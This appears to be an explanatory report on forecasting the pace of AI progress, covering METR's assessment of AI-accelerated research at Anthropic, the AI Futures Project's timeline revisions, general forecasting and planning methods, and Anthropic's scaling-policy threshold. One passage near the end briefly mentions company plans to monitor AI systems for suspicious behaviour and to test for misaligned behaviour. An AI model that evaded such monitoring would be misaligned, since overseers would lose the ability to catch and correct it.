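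A researcher who gives AI agents dozens of ten-minute jobs a day and checks the results can save a lot of time, even if the agents could not manage a full day's project. Naam's data are therefore compatible with METR's conclusion that AI works mostly as an assistant. The two also concern different companies, and Naam used little data from Anthropic because it has published less. As of 23 November, METR's list of updates contained no reply to his analysis.

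### Whether the acceleration will continue

For AI to keep accelerating, its rate of progress has to keep rising. An index whose growth goes from 15 points a year to 30 and stays there shows a single shift from one exponential to a faster one, as in 2024. The successive estimates of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 do not show a continuing rise, because they came from different sets of models and the changes between them are well within the margin of error.

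METR found no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments would stop AI progress in the next 12 months. If AI's help keeps growing and no bottleneck appears, progress could speed up again, which METR calls a significant risk. But METR also reports that its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as new information arrived, and that it isn't confident in its conclusion. Outsiders are least able to judge this part of the assessment because Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis.

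The formula of Cunningham and colleagues offers a rough check. Suppose AI multiplies Anthropic's research effort by 1.7, as METR's central estimates imply, and the other inputs stay as in the original calculation. The strength of the loop is then about 0.2, where 1 is the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Allowing for duplicated work, which means effort has to grow more than progress does, might raise it to about 0.35. Using METR's highest figure for the speed-up would give between 0.3 and 0.5.

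Based on those numbers, AI has raised the pace considerably but could not keep raising it without more staff and chips. The calculation has the same weaknesses as the original, because it averages over more than a year of progress and assumes the return to research is known.

More data from inside Anthropic would help most. McCandlish, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions, wrote on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis of how fast it was progressing "in the coming weeks". It had apparently not done so by late November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) separately concluded that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but that the models may already have crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. According to Scripps News, METR also found that the public version of that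 risk report understated the acceleration at the time.

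## How do forecasters allow for a bend in either direction?

Nobody knows whether Anthropic's faster pace will last, but anyone forecasting AI for 2028 has to assume something about it. Forecasters in other fields have faced this problem for decades and have several ways of dealing with it. Each replaces the assumption of a constant growth rate with another assumption, which can also be wrong.

### Damped trends

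A cautious forecaster can assume that growth will fade. Everette Gardner and Eddie McKenzie set out a way to do this in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (1985). They multiplied the expected growth in each period by a damping factor φ, usually a little below 1, so that every period adds less than the one before. On a logarithmic scale, the forecast for h years ahead is

log A(t + h) = log A(t) + g(φ + φ² + … + φʰ)

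where g is the current growth rate. The table applies this to a technology that starts at 1 and grows at 0.35 a year, as in the three-curve example.

| Damping factor φ | Year 3 | Year 10 | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.3 | 7.8 | 23 |
| 0.98 | 2.7 | 23 | 28 million |
| 1 (no damping) | 2.9 | 33 | no limit |
| 1.02 | 3.0 | 50 | no limit |

With the damping parameter φ set to 0.9, the forecast grows about 8-fold in ten years instead of 33-fold, and it never exceeds about 23 times its starting value. Choosing φ therefore also sets a ceiling, which the forecaster may not notice.

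Damping has a good record in the M competitions, in which Spyros Makridakis and colleagues have tested forecasting methods on large collections of mostly business and economic data since 1982. Gardner and McKenzie found that damping improved accuracy on the 1,001 series from the first competition, especially at longer horizons. In the fourth competition, held in 2018 with 100,000 series, a standard method had an average error of 12.7% with damping and 13.8% without. However, the yearly forecasts in these competitions extended only six years ahead, and few of the series grew as fast as computing.

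Damping would have made forecasts too low for solar capacity and too high for processor clock speeds, two technologies discussed earlier in this report. Solar capacity was 23 gigawatts in 2009 and growing by 40% a year. With φ at 0.9, the forecast for the end of 2024 is about 255 gigawatts, an eighth of the actual 2,000. For clock speeds, the same damping from 2004 gives about 30 gigahertz in 2014, when the fastest desktop processors ran at 4 to 5 gigahertz. A φ of 0.98 would have put solar at about 1,700 gigawatts, close to the actual total, but nobody in 2009 could have known that 0.98 was the right value.

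Forecasters could set φ above 1 to allow for an upward bend, but they rarely do, because any error in the estimated current growth rate then grows faster and faster. A widely used program for the method keeps φ between 0.8 and 0.98 by default. This damping reduces the forecast error if growth slows but increases it if growth speeds up.

### Ceilings from outside the data

Because early data hardly reveal a ceiling, some methods take it from elsewhere. John Fisher and Robert Pry of General Electric did this in *A Simple Substitution Model of Technological Change* (1971). They forecast the share of a market that a new product takes from an old one, such as margarine from butter. A share can't exceed 100%, which settles the ceiling in advance. If f is the new product's share, their model is

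log(f/(1 − f)) = a(t − t₀)

so the left-hand side rises in a straight line, and two good measurements are enough to draw it. Suppose a product's share rises from 2% to 5% in three years. The line then reaches 50% about nine years later and 90% after another seven. Fisher and Pry found that the model described 17 past substitutions well.

The method can still fail if the old product keeps part of the market. If the new product could win only 60% of buyers in the example, its share after nine years would be about 39% instead of 50%. Cesare Marchetti and Nebojsa Nakicenovic applied an extended version of the method to the world's energy supply in 1979 and expected coal's share to keep shrinking towards zero. Instead, the share stopped falling, and coal still supplies about a quarter of the world's energy.

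For new products, companies often use the diffusion model that Frank Bass published in 1969:

dN/dt = (p + qN/m)(m − N)

N is the number of people who have bought the product, m is the number who ever will, p is the tendency to buy independently of others, and q is the tendency to imitate earlier buyers. A company normally estimates m, the ceiling, from surveys or from sales of similar products.

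A wrong m is hard to notice at first. With m at 1 million, p at 0.03 and q at 0.38, sales start at 30,000 a year and peak after about six years at 110,000. With m at 3 million, p at 0.01 and the same q, sales also start at 30,000 and at first grow at nearly the same rate, but they peak after nine years at 300,000. Estimating m from early sales doesn't solve the problem, because Christophe Van den Bulte and Gary Lilien showed in 1997 that such estimates tend to be close to the number of people who have already bought the product, which makes the market look nearly full.

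These models suit forecasts of how many people will use a technology, because the number of possible users is finite. The number of users doesn't cap the speed of a computer or the length of task an AI can complete. Forecasters can look to physics for a limit on these, but it is often too far away to affect the next ten years.

### Reacting to a break

In *Forecasting Economic Time Series* (1998) and later work, Michael Clements and David Hendry argued that economic forecasts go badly wrong mainly because some average, such as the usual growth rate, suddenly shifts, rather than because the model is slightly mistaken. A forecaster who keeps using the old average then errs in the same direction every time.

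Forecasters can add the latest forecast error to the next forecast, or extend the most recent growth rate instead of the long-run average. Both methods let the forecast catch up soon after a shift, even if the forecaster doesn't know what caused it. But both also make the forecast respond to chance fluctuations.

The random walk with drift lets us quantify this trade-off. The table compares a forecaster who averages the last 16 yearly changes with one who uses only the last two. Both forecast five years ahead, and the entries give the typical error as a factor. In the second row of each pair, the growth rate doubled from 0.35 to 0.7 two years before the forecast.

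| Typical yearly shock | What happened | Last 16 changes | Last 2 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Growth rate stayed the same | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.15 | Growth rate doubled | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | Growth rate stayed the same | 3.6 | 8.1 |
| 0.5 | Growth rate doubled | 7.4 | 8.1 |

For a technology with small shocks, relying on recent data makes forecasts only slightly worse when nothing has changed and much better when something has. With shocks of 0.5, a forecaster who reacts to an apparent doubling does worse even when the doubling is real. Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann (2007) similarly found that keeping some data from before a known break can improve a forecast, because the added precision can outweigh the bias.

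Epoch AI looked for such a break in AI. Across the three measures that showed acceleration, a pair of separate straight lines best predicted unseen data. That favours a change from one steady rate to another over a rate that keeps rising, at least in data since 2023, but it does not rule out a second change.

### Giving each curve a probability

A forecaster who can't tell which curve is right can keep several and give each a probability. In the three-curve example, the logistic, exponential and hyperbolic values in year 10 were 25, 33 and 412. With weights of 25%, 50% and 25%, the median forecast is 33 and the mean is 126. The median would still be 33 if the hyperbolic value were a million. The mean depends mostly on the hyperbolic curve, which has a one-in-four chance of being right, and none of the three values is close to 126. Either number would mislead someone who didn't see the whole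 distribution.

The mean becomes useless as the hyperbolic curve approaches infinity. In year 14, a 1% weight on the hyperbolic curve would raise the mean above three million, although the values of the other two curves are 58 and 134.

New measurements change the weights slowly at first. Suppose each measurement has a typical error of 15%, and the one for year 3 is 3.25, exactly on the hyperbolic curve. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by how well its curve predicted the result, so the hyperbolic weight rises only from 25% to 33%. A measurement exactly on that curve in year 6 would raise the weight above 99%, because by then the hyperbolic value is nearly twice the exponential one.

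Forecasters still have to choose the starting weights by judgement, and data cannot raise the weight of a curve they left out. Even so, combining methods still tends to improve accuracy. In the fourth M competition, 12 of the 17 most accurate entries combined several methods.

### How the AI Futures Project let doubling times shorten

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, is a good example of how these techniques work in practice because it has used most of them and published its revisions. Its forecasters include Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland.

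One of the two models behind the original scenario of April 2025 combined different growth curves for the task time horizon. Each forecaster gave a probability of about 40% to exponential growth and about 40% to faster-than-exponential growth. On the faster curve, the horizon at 80% success started at 15 minutes and first doubled in 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10% less time than the last. The doubling times therefore add up to 45 months, after which the horizon is infinite.

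One forecaster estimated that a "superhuman coder" would need a horizon of a month and a half of work, and another estimated ten years. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, this 80-fold difference would move the date by more than two years. On the faster curve it would move the date by less than eight months, so the assumed shape of the curve mattered more than the required horizon.

In a 2025 critique of the model, a computational physicist who writes as titotal objected that the 10% had no range around it, although the result depended heavily on that number. He also showed that the date of the infinite horizon doesn't depend on where the curve starts. One reader changed the starting point in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the median date for a superhuman coder was still 2035.

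The forecasters had cited the recent speed-up in METR's data as support for their curve. In a critique, titotal replied that many curves steepen, so a speed-up is only weak evidence for this one. Lifland checked the critique for factual errors, accepted parts of it, and replaced the fixed 10% with a range in a newer version.

In its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, AI Futures Project says it never asked people to trust the model completely, and argues that a model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone. This is a fair defence of modelling, since titotal could find the weak assumption only because the group had written it down. It defends this particular model less well, because if a curve gives nearly the same date whatever the present level of AI, that date comes mostly from the forecasters' judgement.

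### The revisions

The group replaced the model in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the forecasters now assumed that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

They also began to measure progress against their own scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that AI was advancing at about 65% of the scenario's pace on the measures they could quantify. At that pace, an event due 20 months into the scenario would happen after about 31. The estimate was higher when they treated every prediction separately instead of grouping similar ones, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. A later note raised the overall estimate to about 75% as more data came in.

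In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (April 2026) moved their forecasts for an "automated coder" to earlier dates. They define this milestone as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

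This revision combined new data with new assumptions. The forecasters added recent models, which had continued the fast trend since 2024, and adopted METR's new set of tasks, which has a steeper trend. Partly for these reasons, Kokotajlo and Lifland cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, respectively.

Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, that change alone brings his forecast date forward by about six months, a third of his revision. No measurement shows that one year is the right requirement.

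By August the group had lost some confidence in the time horizon as a guide. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead note in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. They added two other ways to estimate when such a coder will arrive, one based on the revenue of AI companies and the other on coding uplift (how many times faster engineers work with AI).

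The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that the speed that AI adds, which is uplift minus 1, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the added speed, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The added speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the arrival of the automated coder in May 2028.

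The forecast date depends on how far one trusts engineers' reports. An internal survey at Anthropic gave an average uplift of 4, and after a correction for one unusually strong model, the surveys implied a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Those figures give a date of May 2027. METR's follow-up developer trial found uplifts of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low. Starting from 1.04 with a five-month doubling time gives a date of spring 2030.

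After weighing all three methods and other evidence, the forecasters gave these dates for an automated coder, assuming that companies would go as fast as technology allows:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

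The medians had moved only a few months since April, mostly because of new methods rather than a surprising measurement. The forecasters were somewhat reassured that the three methods gave similar dates. But the same people had chosen the inputs for all three, and they acknowledged that they might have favoured values that confirmed their views. The 90% dates, which are 40 years apart, are probably a better guide to the uncertainty than the agreement between methods.

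### The November revision

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, the group announced a much larger change. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from METR's estimates that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. All the forecasters now thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. This milestone is harder than the automated coder, because it requires an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than the best human researchers working without AI.

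According to Zvi, Lifland's median for this milestone moved from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance before 2029.

The group used several methods.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only model runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent trend in research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in speed-up per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
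| Extend the share of work that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |

The first method is a form of Bayes' rule. The model produces thousands of possible histories from different inputs, and the forecasters discard those that don't match the new evidence. If the model is sound, the remaining runs show what to expect next. But here fewer than one run in 25 remains, even in Kokotajlo's version. Those few have unusual combinations of inputs, and if the model leaves out something important, they may match the evidence for the wrong reason. When the runs also had to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted dates were later. Lifland and colleagues did not treat the February date as their overall forecast, and they then examined why the model had given the new evidence such a low probability.

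New data played a larger part in this revision than in any earlier one, but the 1.7 figure depends on METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration, which readers can't check.

How far one surprising report should move a forecast depends partly on how likely the forecaster thought the change was beforehand. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance to a speed-up of this size, and METR would report one 80% of the time if it were real and 5% of the time if it weren't. After the report, the forecaster should put the chance that it is real at 40%. A forecaster who started at 15% should arrive at 74%. The 4% came from a model that its makers now consider mistaken, so a higher starting point may be reasonable. But filtering the runs in effect skips this calculation and treats the speed-up as certain.

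Zvi agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also asks why anyone needed METR's report when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster pace for months. If he is right, part of the November change was a delayed response to older evidence.

The group's comparison with *AI 2027* depends heavily on the measure chosen. In August the forecasters judged that AI was advancing at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. In November they calculated that the speed-up from AI had reached 1.7, five months ahead of the scenario, which would not have reached that level until about April 2027. Naam's records from OpenAI and Google showed far shorter task horizons than the scenario implied. Naam argues that forecasters built their models before such records existed and should now rely on the records instead.

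The disagreement should not last long. If the late-2027 dates pass and companies still need their researchers, anyone who blames a deliberate slowdown would have to show that one happened.

### Questions that depend on a condition

Conditional questions, about how likely one event is if another happens first, show what would change a forecaster's mind in a way that a single date doesn't. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of this kind that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. The participants were eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters.

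The main question was whether AI progress would triple in speed. METR measured progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power. If a new model uses twice the computing power of an old one, and its algorithms need half as much to do equally well, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress would count as tripling if effective compute grew by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024, so the period would have to start by the beginning of 2027.

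| Condition | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI does better than human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The superforecasters more than doubled their estimate while the experts' median hardly moved, and most of the gap between the groups disappeared. If AI succeeded on such projects, the more sceptical superforecasters would have to change their minds far more than the experts would.

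Neither group would learn much from another possible result, AI beating people on the day-long research tasks in a benchmark called RE-Bench, because many participants already expected it by 2027. The overall chance of an event is the average of its chances with and without a given result, weighted by how likely each outcome is. An indicator is therefore useful only if its outcome is still in doubt. If a forecaster is 90% sure of a test result and gives the event a 20% chance overall, the result can raise that chance to at most about 22%.

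The groups still disagreed widely about how faster progress would affect the world. The survey asked about four extreme outcomes, including a halving or doubling of global energy use within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each outcome, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration did not close the gap, so more evidence about the speed of AI research would leave much of this disagreement unresolved. METR warns that the sample was small and that some answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so the medians could easily change with other participants.

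### Indicators that move first

A leading indicator is a measurement that tends to change before the quantity a forecaster cares about. For AI research, the productivity of programmers and researchers is an obvious candidate, since they would have to work faster before better models could arrive sooner.

AI's effect on productivity is hard to measure well. After the trouble with its developer trial, METR (2026) proposed shorter, more intensive experiments in which more people would follow the rules. In its survey of AI use, METR (2026) also separates gains in speed from gains in value. If AI lets a researcher make 20 charts in the time one used to take, speed has risen 20-fold. But the team may have needed only two of them, so a forecast based on speed alone would be too high.

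A more direct indicator is the time between generations of a model. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, suggests checking whether AI's help with code and experiments brings the next model sooner, and then whether that model shortens the following cycle as well. The second check matters more, because a one-off gain in efficiency would pass the first. It requires at least three intervals, or a year and a half if each lasts six months. Companies may hold back a finished model for safety or commercial reasons, so the date training ends is a better measure than the release date, but they seldom publish it.

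## How can anyone plan when the pace itself is uncertain?

Many planners can't wait a year and a half for three generations of a model. A laboratory buying a computer, or a city building flood defences, has to commit money before anyone knows whether a growth rate will last. The harm from misjudging the rate depends on the plan, and buying a computer is simple enough that the harm can be calculated exactly.

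### When waiting is faster

In 1999 Chris Gottbrath and four colleagues at the University of Arizona wrote a half-serious paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. Their researcher buys one computer and runs a whole job on it. If computers double in speed every 18 months, a job that would take W months today, started after a delay of s months, finishes after

T = s + W × 2^(−s/18)

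months. Another month's delay pays as long as it shortens the job by more than a month. That stops being true once the job would take 18/ln 2 months, or about 26. The researcher should therefore start a shorter job at once, and delay a longer one until computers can do it in 26 months.

If progress continues as expected, a researcher with a 120-month job will finish soonest by waiting about 40 months to start. The job will then take 26 months, so it will be done after 66 months instead of 120. But if progress stops on the day the researcher decides to wait, the job will be done after 160 months.

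A slowdown does little harm to this plan. If the doubling time turns out to be 36 months, the researcher who waited 40 months finishes after about 96. Someone who had known the true rate from the start would have finished less than a week earlier. Waiting is a bad choice only if progress nearly stops.

Andrew Kennedy applied the same reasoning to spaceflight in *Interstellar Travel: The Wait Calculation and the Incentive Trap of Progress* (2006), using a voyage to Barnard's Star, about six light years away. A faster ship may overtake a crew that leaves too early. Suppose the trip would take 12,000 years at today's speeds, and speeds double every century. The best time to leave is in about 640 years, when the trip would take 144 years. No ship that leaves earlier or later would arrive sooner. Kennedy's trap is that people who always expect a faster ship may never leave. He argues that, at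 a given growth rate, waiting past a certain date only delays arrival.

Both calculations assume that technology improves whether or not anyone uses it. That is reasonable for one researcher, whose purchase does not affect the computer industry, but doubtful for a whole civilisation. If engineers learn by building, as Wright's law implies, ships will not get faster while everyone waits to build them.

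### The Collingridge dilemma

Governments have a similar timing problem when they decide whether to regulate a technology. David Collingridge of the University of Aston described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and households depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

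Leaded petrol is an example. Engineers at General Motors discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and carmakers and refineries then spent half a century designing engines and fuel that relied on it. The United States did not completely ban leaded petrol for road vehicles until 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

Doctors warned about lead in gasoline in the 1920s, after workers who made the additive died. The doctors lacked the power to stop its use more than they lacked information, so better forecasts alone would not have been enough. Governments can sometimes control a technology even after it is in wide use. In 1987 they agreed to cut the use of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, decades after those chemicals had become standard in refrigerators. It helped that manufacturers could develop substitutes.

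Acceleration makes the dilemma worse by shortening the time between the first evidence and widespread dependence. Suppose officials notice a problem when 1% of people use a technology, and need two years to introduce a rule. If use follows a logistic curve and initially doubles every year, about 4% of people will use it when the rule takes effect. If use initially doubles every four months, about 39% will.

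### Does the law lag behind technology?

Larry Downes argued in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Others call this gap the pacing problem.

American email law is a good example. In 1986 Congress required investigators to get a warrant for stored emails up to 180 days old, but let them obtain older ones more easily. Storage was expensive, and people rarely left messages on a provider's computer for long. Two decades later, many people kept years of private correspondence there, and the old rule still applied.

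The same case also supports an objection, because general principles about searches, fraud or negligence can cover a new technology without a new statute. In 2010 a federal appeals court relied on the Fourth Amendment, ratified in 1791, to rule that investigators needed a warrant for the contents of emails, however old the emails were. Downes's comparison is also loose, because a chip with twice as many transistors does not require twice as many laws. The law falls behind when a technology lets people do something that existing rules handle badly, and we can't tell from a growth rate how often that happens.

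Official advice can go out of date too. The International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, first appeared in January 2025. Its writers planned to publish annually, but they added a shorter update later that year. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that a yearly edition could not keep up. For instance, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5% to 25% since the start of the year.

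AI's task time horizon reportedly rose from 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August, doubling about every four and a half months. At that rate, a published figure would be too low by a factor of more than six after a year, and by about two and a half after six months. Publishing more often therefore helps a good deal, but it leaves reviewers less time to check each edition and doesn't make the governments that read it act faster.

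### Keeping options open

Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies they could change later, to build in small units, and to learn from mistakes while the consequences were still minor. He did not think better prediction would solve his dilemma.

One such option for the researcher with the 120-month job is to start now and move the unfinished work to a new computer after 40 months. The table gives the number of months until the job is done.

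| Computer speed | Start now | Wait 40 months | Start now, switch after 40 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 9 months | 120 | 46 | 44 |
| Doubles every 18 months | 120 | 66 | 57 |
| Doubles every 36 months | 120 | 96 | 77 |
| Stops improving | 120 | 160 | 120 |

Switching is at least as fast as the other plans in every row, but it requires a second computer and a program that will run on both. Most options also cost money. A port that may need to expand has to buy the land early, and a company that wants to be able to cancel a contract pays more for it. The wider the range of growth rates a planner considers plausible, the more such an option is worth.

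### Plans that do tolerably well in many futures

Robust decision making is a method for choosing a plan without first agreeing on a forecast. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). An analyst uses a computer to test each plan in a very large number of possible futures. For each future, the analyst records the plan's regret, which is how much worse it does than the best plan for that future. The analyst then looks for conditions that make a promising plan fail, changes the plan to deal with them, and runs the test again.

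In the computer example, suppose buying the second machine is as bad as 15 months of delay. Starting now has a regret of 74 months if speeds double every nine months, and waiting has a regret of 40 months if progress stops. The regret from switching never exceeds 15 months. If speeds double every 18 months, as expected, switching is six months worse than waiting, but it is safer in the other cases.

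Lempert and his colleagues used the method to study how fast governments should try to reduce the pollution that comes with economic growth over the next century. Every fixed policy they tried did badly in some futures. A policy that set a target, then relaxed it if the cost proved too high, did tolerably well in many more futures.

The method doesn't require a probability for each future at the start, as a mixture of growth curves does, but someone still has to decide which futures to include, and that choice can determine the result. A list containing only growth rates close to the recent one will make every plan look safer than it is. If the list includes the hyperbolic curve a few months before it reaches infinity, that case can outweigh all the others. The analysis also takes time, during which the technology keeps changing.

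### The Thames and its triggers

An adaptive plan sets out several possible courses of action and the measurements that would lead planners to switch between them. The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan, published in 2012, does this for London's flood defences. The agency expected the sea to rise by roughly 90 centimetres by 2100, but also considered a rise of up to 2.7 metres. Building for the worst case immediately would have been expensive and might have proved unnecessary.

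The Environment Agency's Thames Estuary 2100 plan starts with work that is useful in any case, such as maintaining and raising the existing walls, and leaves larger choices for later. The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the defences and development along the river, and reviews the whole plan every ten years. It is due to decide how to upgrade or replace the Thames Barrier by about 2040, so that work can finish by 2070. The first full review, published in 2023, moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050.

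This approach has drawbacks. The agency has to keep measuring for decades, future governments have to keep paying, and local authorities have to leave room for walls and barriers that nobody may ever build. Deferring a decision also lets a later government defer it again.

A trigger also has to allow for the time needed to act on it. Sea level rises slowly enough for a 30-year lead time to be practical. For a quantity that grows exponentially, the trigger has to be at a fraction 2^(−L/d) of the level planners want to be ready for, where L is the time they need and d is the doubling time. If they need a year and the doubling time is seven months, the trigger should be at about 30% of that level. If the doubling time then shortens to four months, they have less than seven months to act instead of 12. If they also take six months to notice that the quantity has passed the trigger, less than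 one month remains.

A lower trigger would give companies and governments more time, but it would also cause more false alarms. A technology may pass 10% of the level in question and then flatten out, after they have paid for precautions they didn't need.

### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's precautions for increasingly capable AI, has a threshold for automated research that an acceleration in AI progress can trigger. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways the company can meet it. The company could have a model able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it could "observe or expect" AI capabilities to advance as much in one year as they would in two at the baseline pace.

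The doubling counts only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Under the policy, Anthropic compares the pace with both the progress it would have expected without much help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.

Doubling the pace of AI progress requires far more than doubling researchers' productivity. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much more. Cotra works at METR but wrote in her own name and had not seen the unredacted assessment. Progress comes partly from growth in computing power, so if that growth stays the same, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share in it. If experiments matter as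 much as researchers' labour, labour has to increase by a factor of 4 to 9, the square of that range. Faster work also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so she suggests that the present factor may be about 10.

If she is roughly right, a trigger based on productivity would have warned Anthropic earlier than one based on pace. But it would have relied on staff estimates that METR considers very weak evidence.

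In an August 2026 document covering developments up to 15 July, the company reported that it had not met the threshold. SiliconANGLE notes that the company was less confident of this than before. Zinner writes that its leading indicators pointed to a speed-up of less than a factor of 2, and that it was fairly confident the 2025 acceleration had begun for reasons other than AI.

METR compared the public report with a private version and other internal data. It calculated that the private report's own figures implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

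Nobody can measure the pace of AI precisely enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's later estimate for Anthropic, as quoted by The Indian Express, was 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the interval stayed proportionally as wide, its lower end would not reach 2 until the estimate was about 2.5, so a company that waited for clear statistical proof would act long after the pace had probably passed 2. A company that acted as soon as the interval included 2 would act at an estimate of about 1.4, when the true pace was probably well below 2.

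Letting an expected doubling meet the threshold is a sensible way to deal with this. Researchers do the work behind a benchmark result months before anyone sees the score, so a threshold that requires observed results will be triggered late. Anthropic seems to have reached the same view. Zinner reports that on 2 November the company told prospective investors that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it occurred. On 10 November it said it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Four days earlier, Cotra had concluded from METR's findings that the company had already crossed it.

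The August report's evidence and the new determination are dated almost four months apart. At twice the old pace, that is nearly eight months' worth of progress. Zvi remarks in *Anthropic Risk Report* that even a one-month gap between the coverage date and publication now seems long, though it would have seemed fine a year earlier.

Expectations are harder for outsiders to check than results. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not publish. The filing does not name the models or give the size of the expected speed-up. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that evaluators such as METR still need a company's permission for access. A government that wanted to tie its plans to this threshold would have to rely on Anthropic to announce that it had been crossed.

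A trigger is also only as useful as the action that follows it. An earlier version of the policy required Anthropic to stop training if its AI crossed a threshold, unless the company could be certain that the AI would be safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company replaced this rule with more flexible responses, partly because an executive saw little sense in pausing while competitors raced ahead.

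The measures now planned include recording critical development work, using AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and testing models more systematically for misaligned behaviour. Rodriguez says Anthropic meant to have taken serious steps on security and monitoring by the time it reached the threshold. When it announced that it had reached the threshold, it was still evaluating the implications. An earlier trigger would have been more useful for preparations that had to be complete by then.

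The threshold can also move. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated definition for automated research among the policy changes since the previous edition. Zvi finds the new wording acceptable but no longer takes such thresholds literally. He expects companies to find a way around a threshold if crossing it seems harmless, and to act early if a model is obviously dangerous. That flexibility could prevent a burdensome response to a chance difference between 1.97 and 2.03. But it weakens the promise, since a company under pressure to release a model will find reasons to think a particular crossing is harmless.

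### The semiconductor roadmap

Rapid growth need not make planning hard. For more than two decades, chipmakers relied on an exponential trend to coordinate one of the world's most complicated supply chains.

The American semiconductor industry produced its first shared roadmap in the early 1990s, and companies from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined at the end of the decade. The roadmap set out how small chip features would have to be over about the next 15 years, and what each part of the manufacturing process would have to do to make them. Specialists coloured a requirement red if nobody knew how to manufacture a solution. They published a full new edition every two years, with updates in between.

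A company that makes lenses or chemicals for chip factories has to begin work years before a chipmaker needs the product. If it finishes too early, it has no customers, and if it finishes late, its customers may be unable to use their other new machines. Moore's law was partly a forecast and partly a plan, and it reduced both risks by giving the industry a common timetable. The timetable also helped to keep the trend going, because every company expected its rivals to meet the schedule and invested enough to keep up.

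The industry could work this way because it agreed on the rate, but an error in that rate could mislead everyone at once, as happened with clock speed. The 2001 edition projected that processors would run at nearly 29 gigahertz by 2016, several times what desktop computers achieved, and later editions cut the figures sharply. The roadmap also depended on companies needing the same things at the same time. As transistors became harder to shrink and companies' needs diverged, the industry ended the series with an edition published in 2016.

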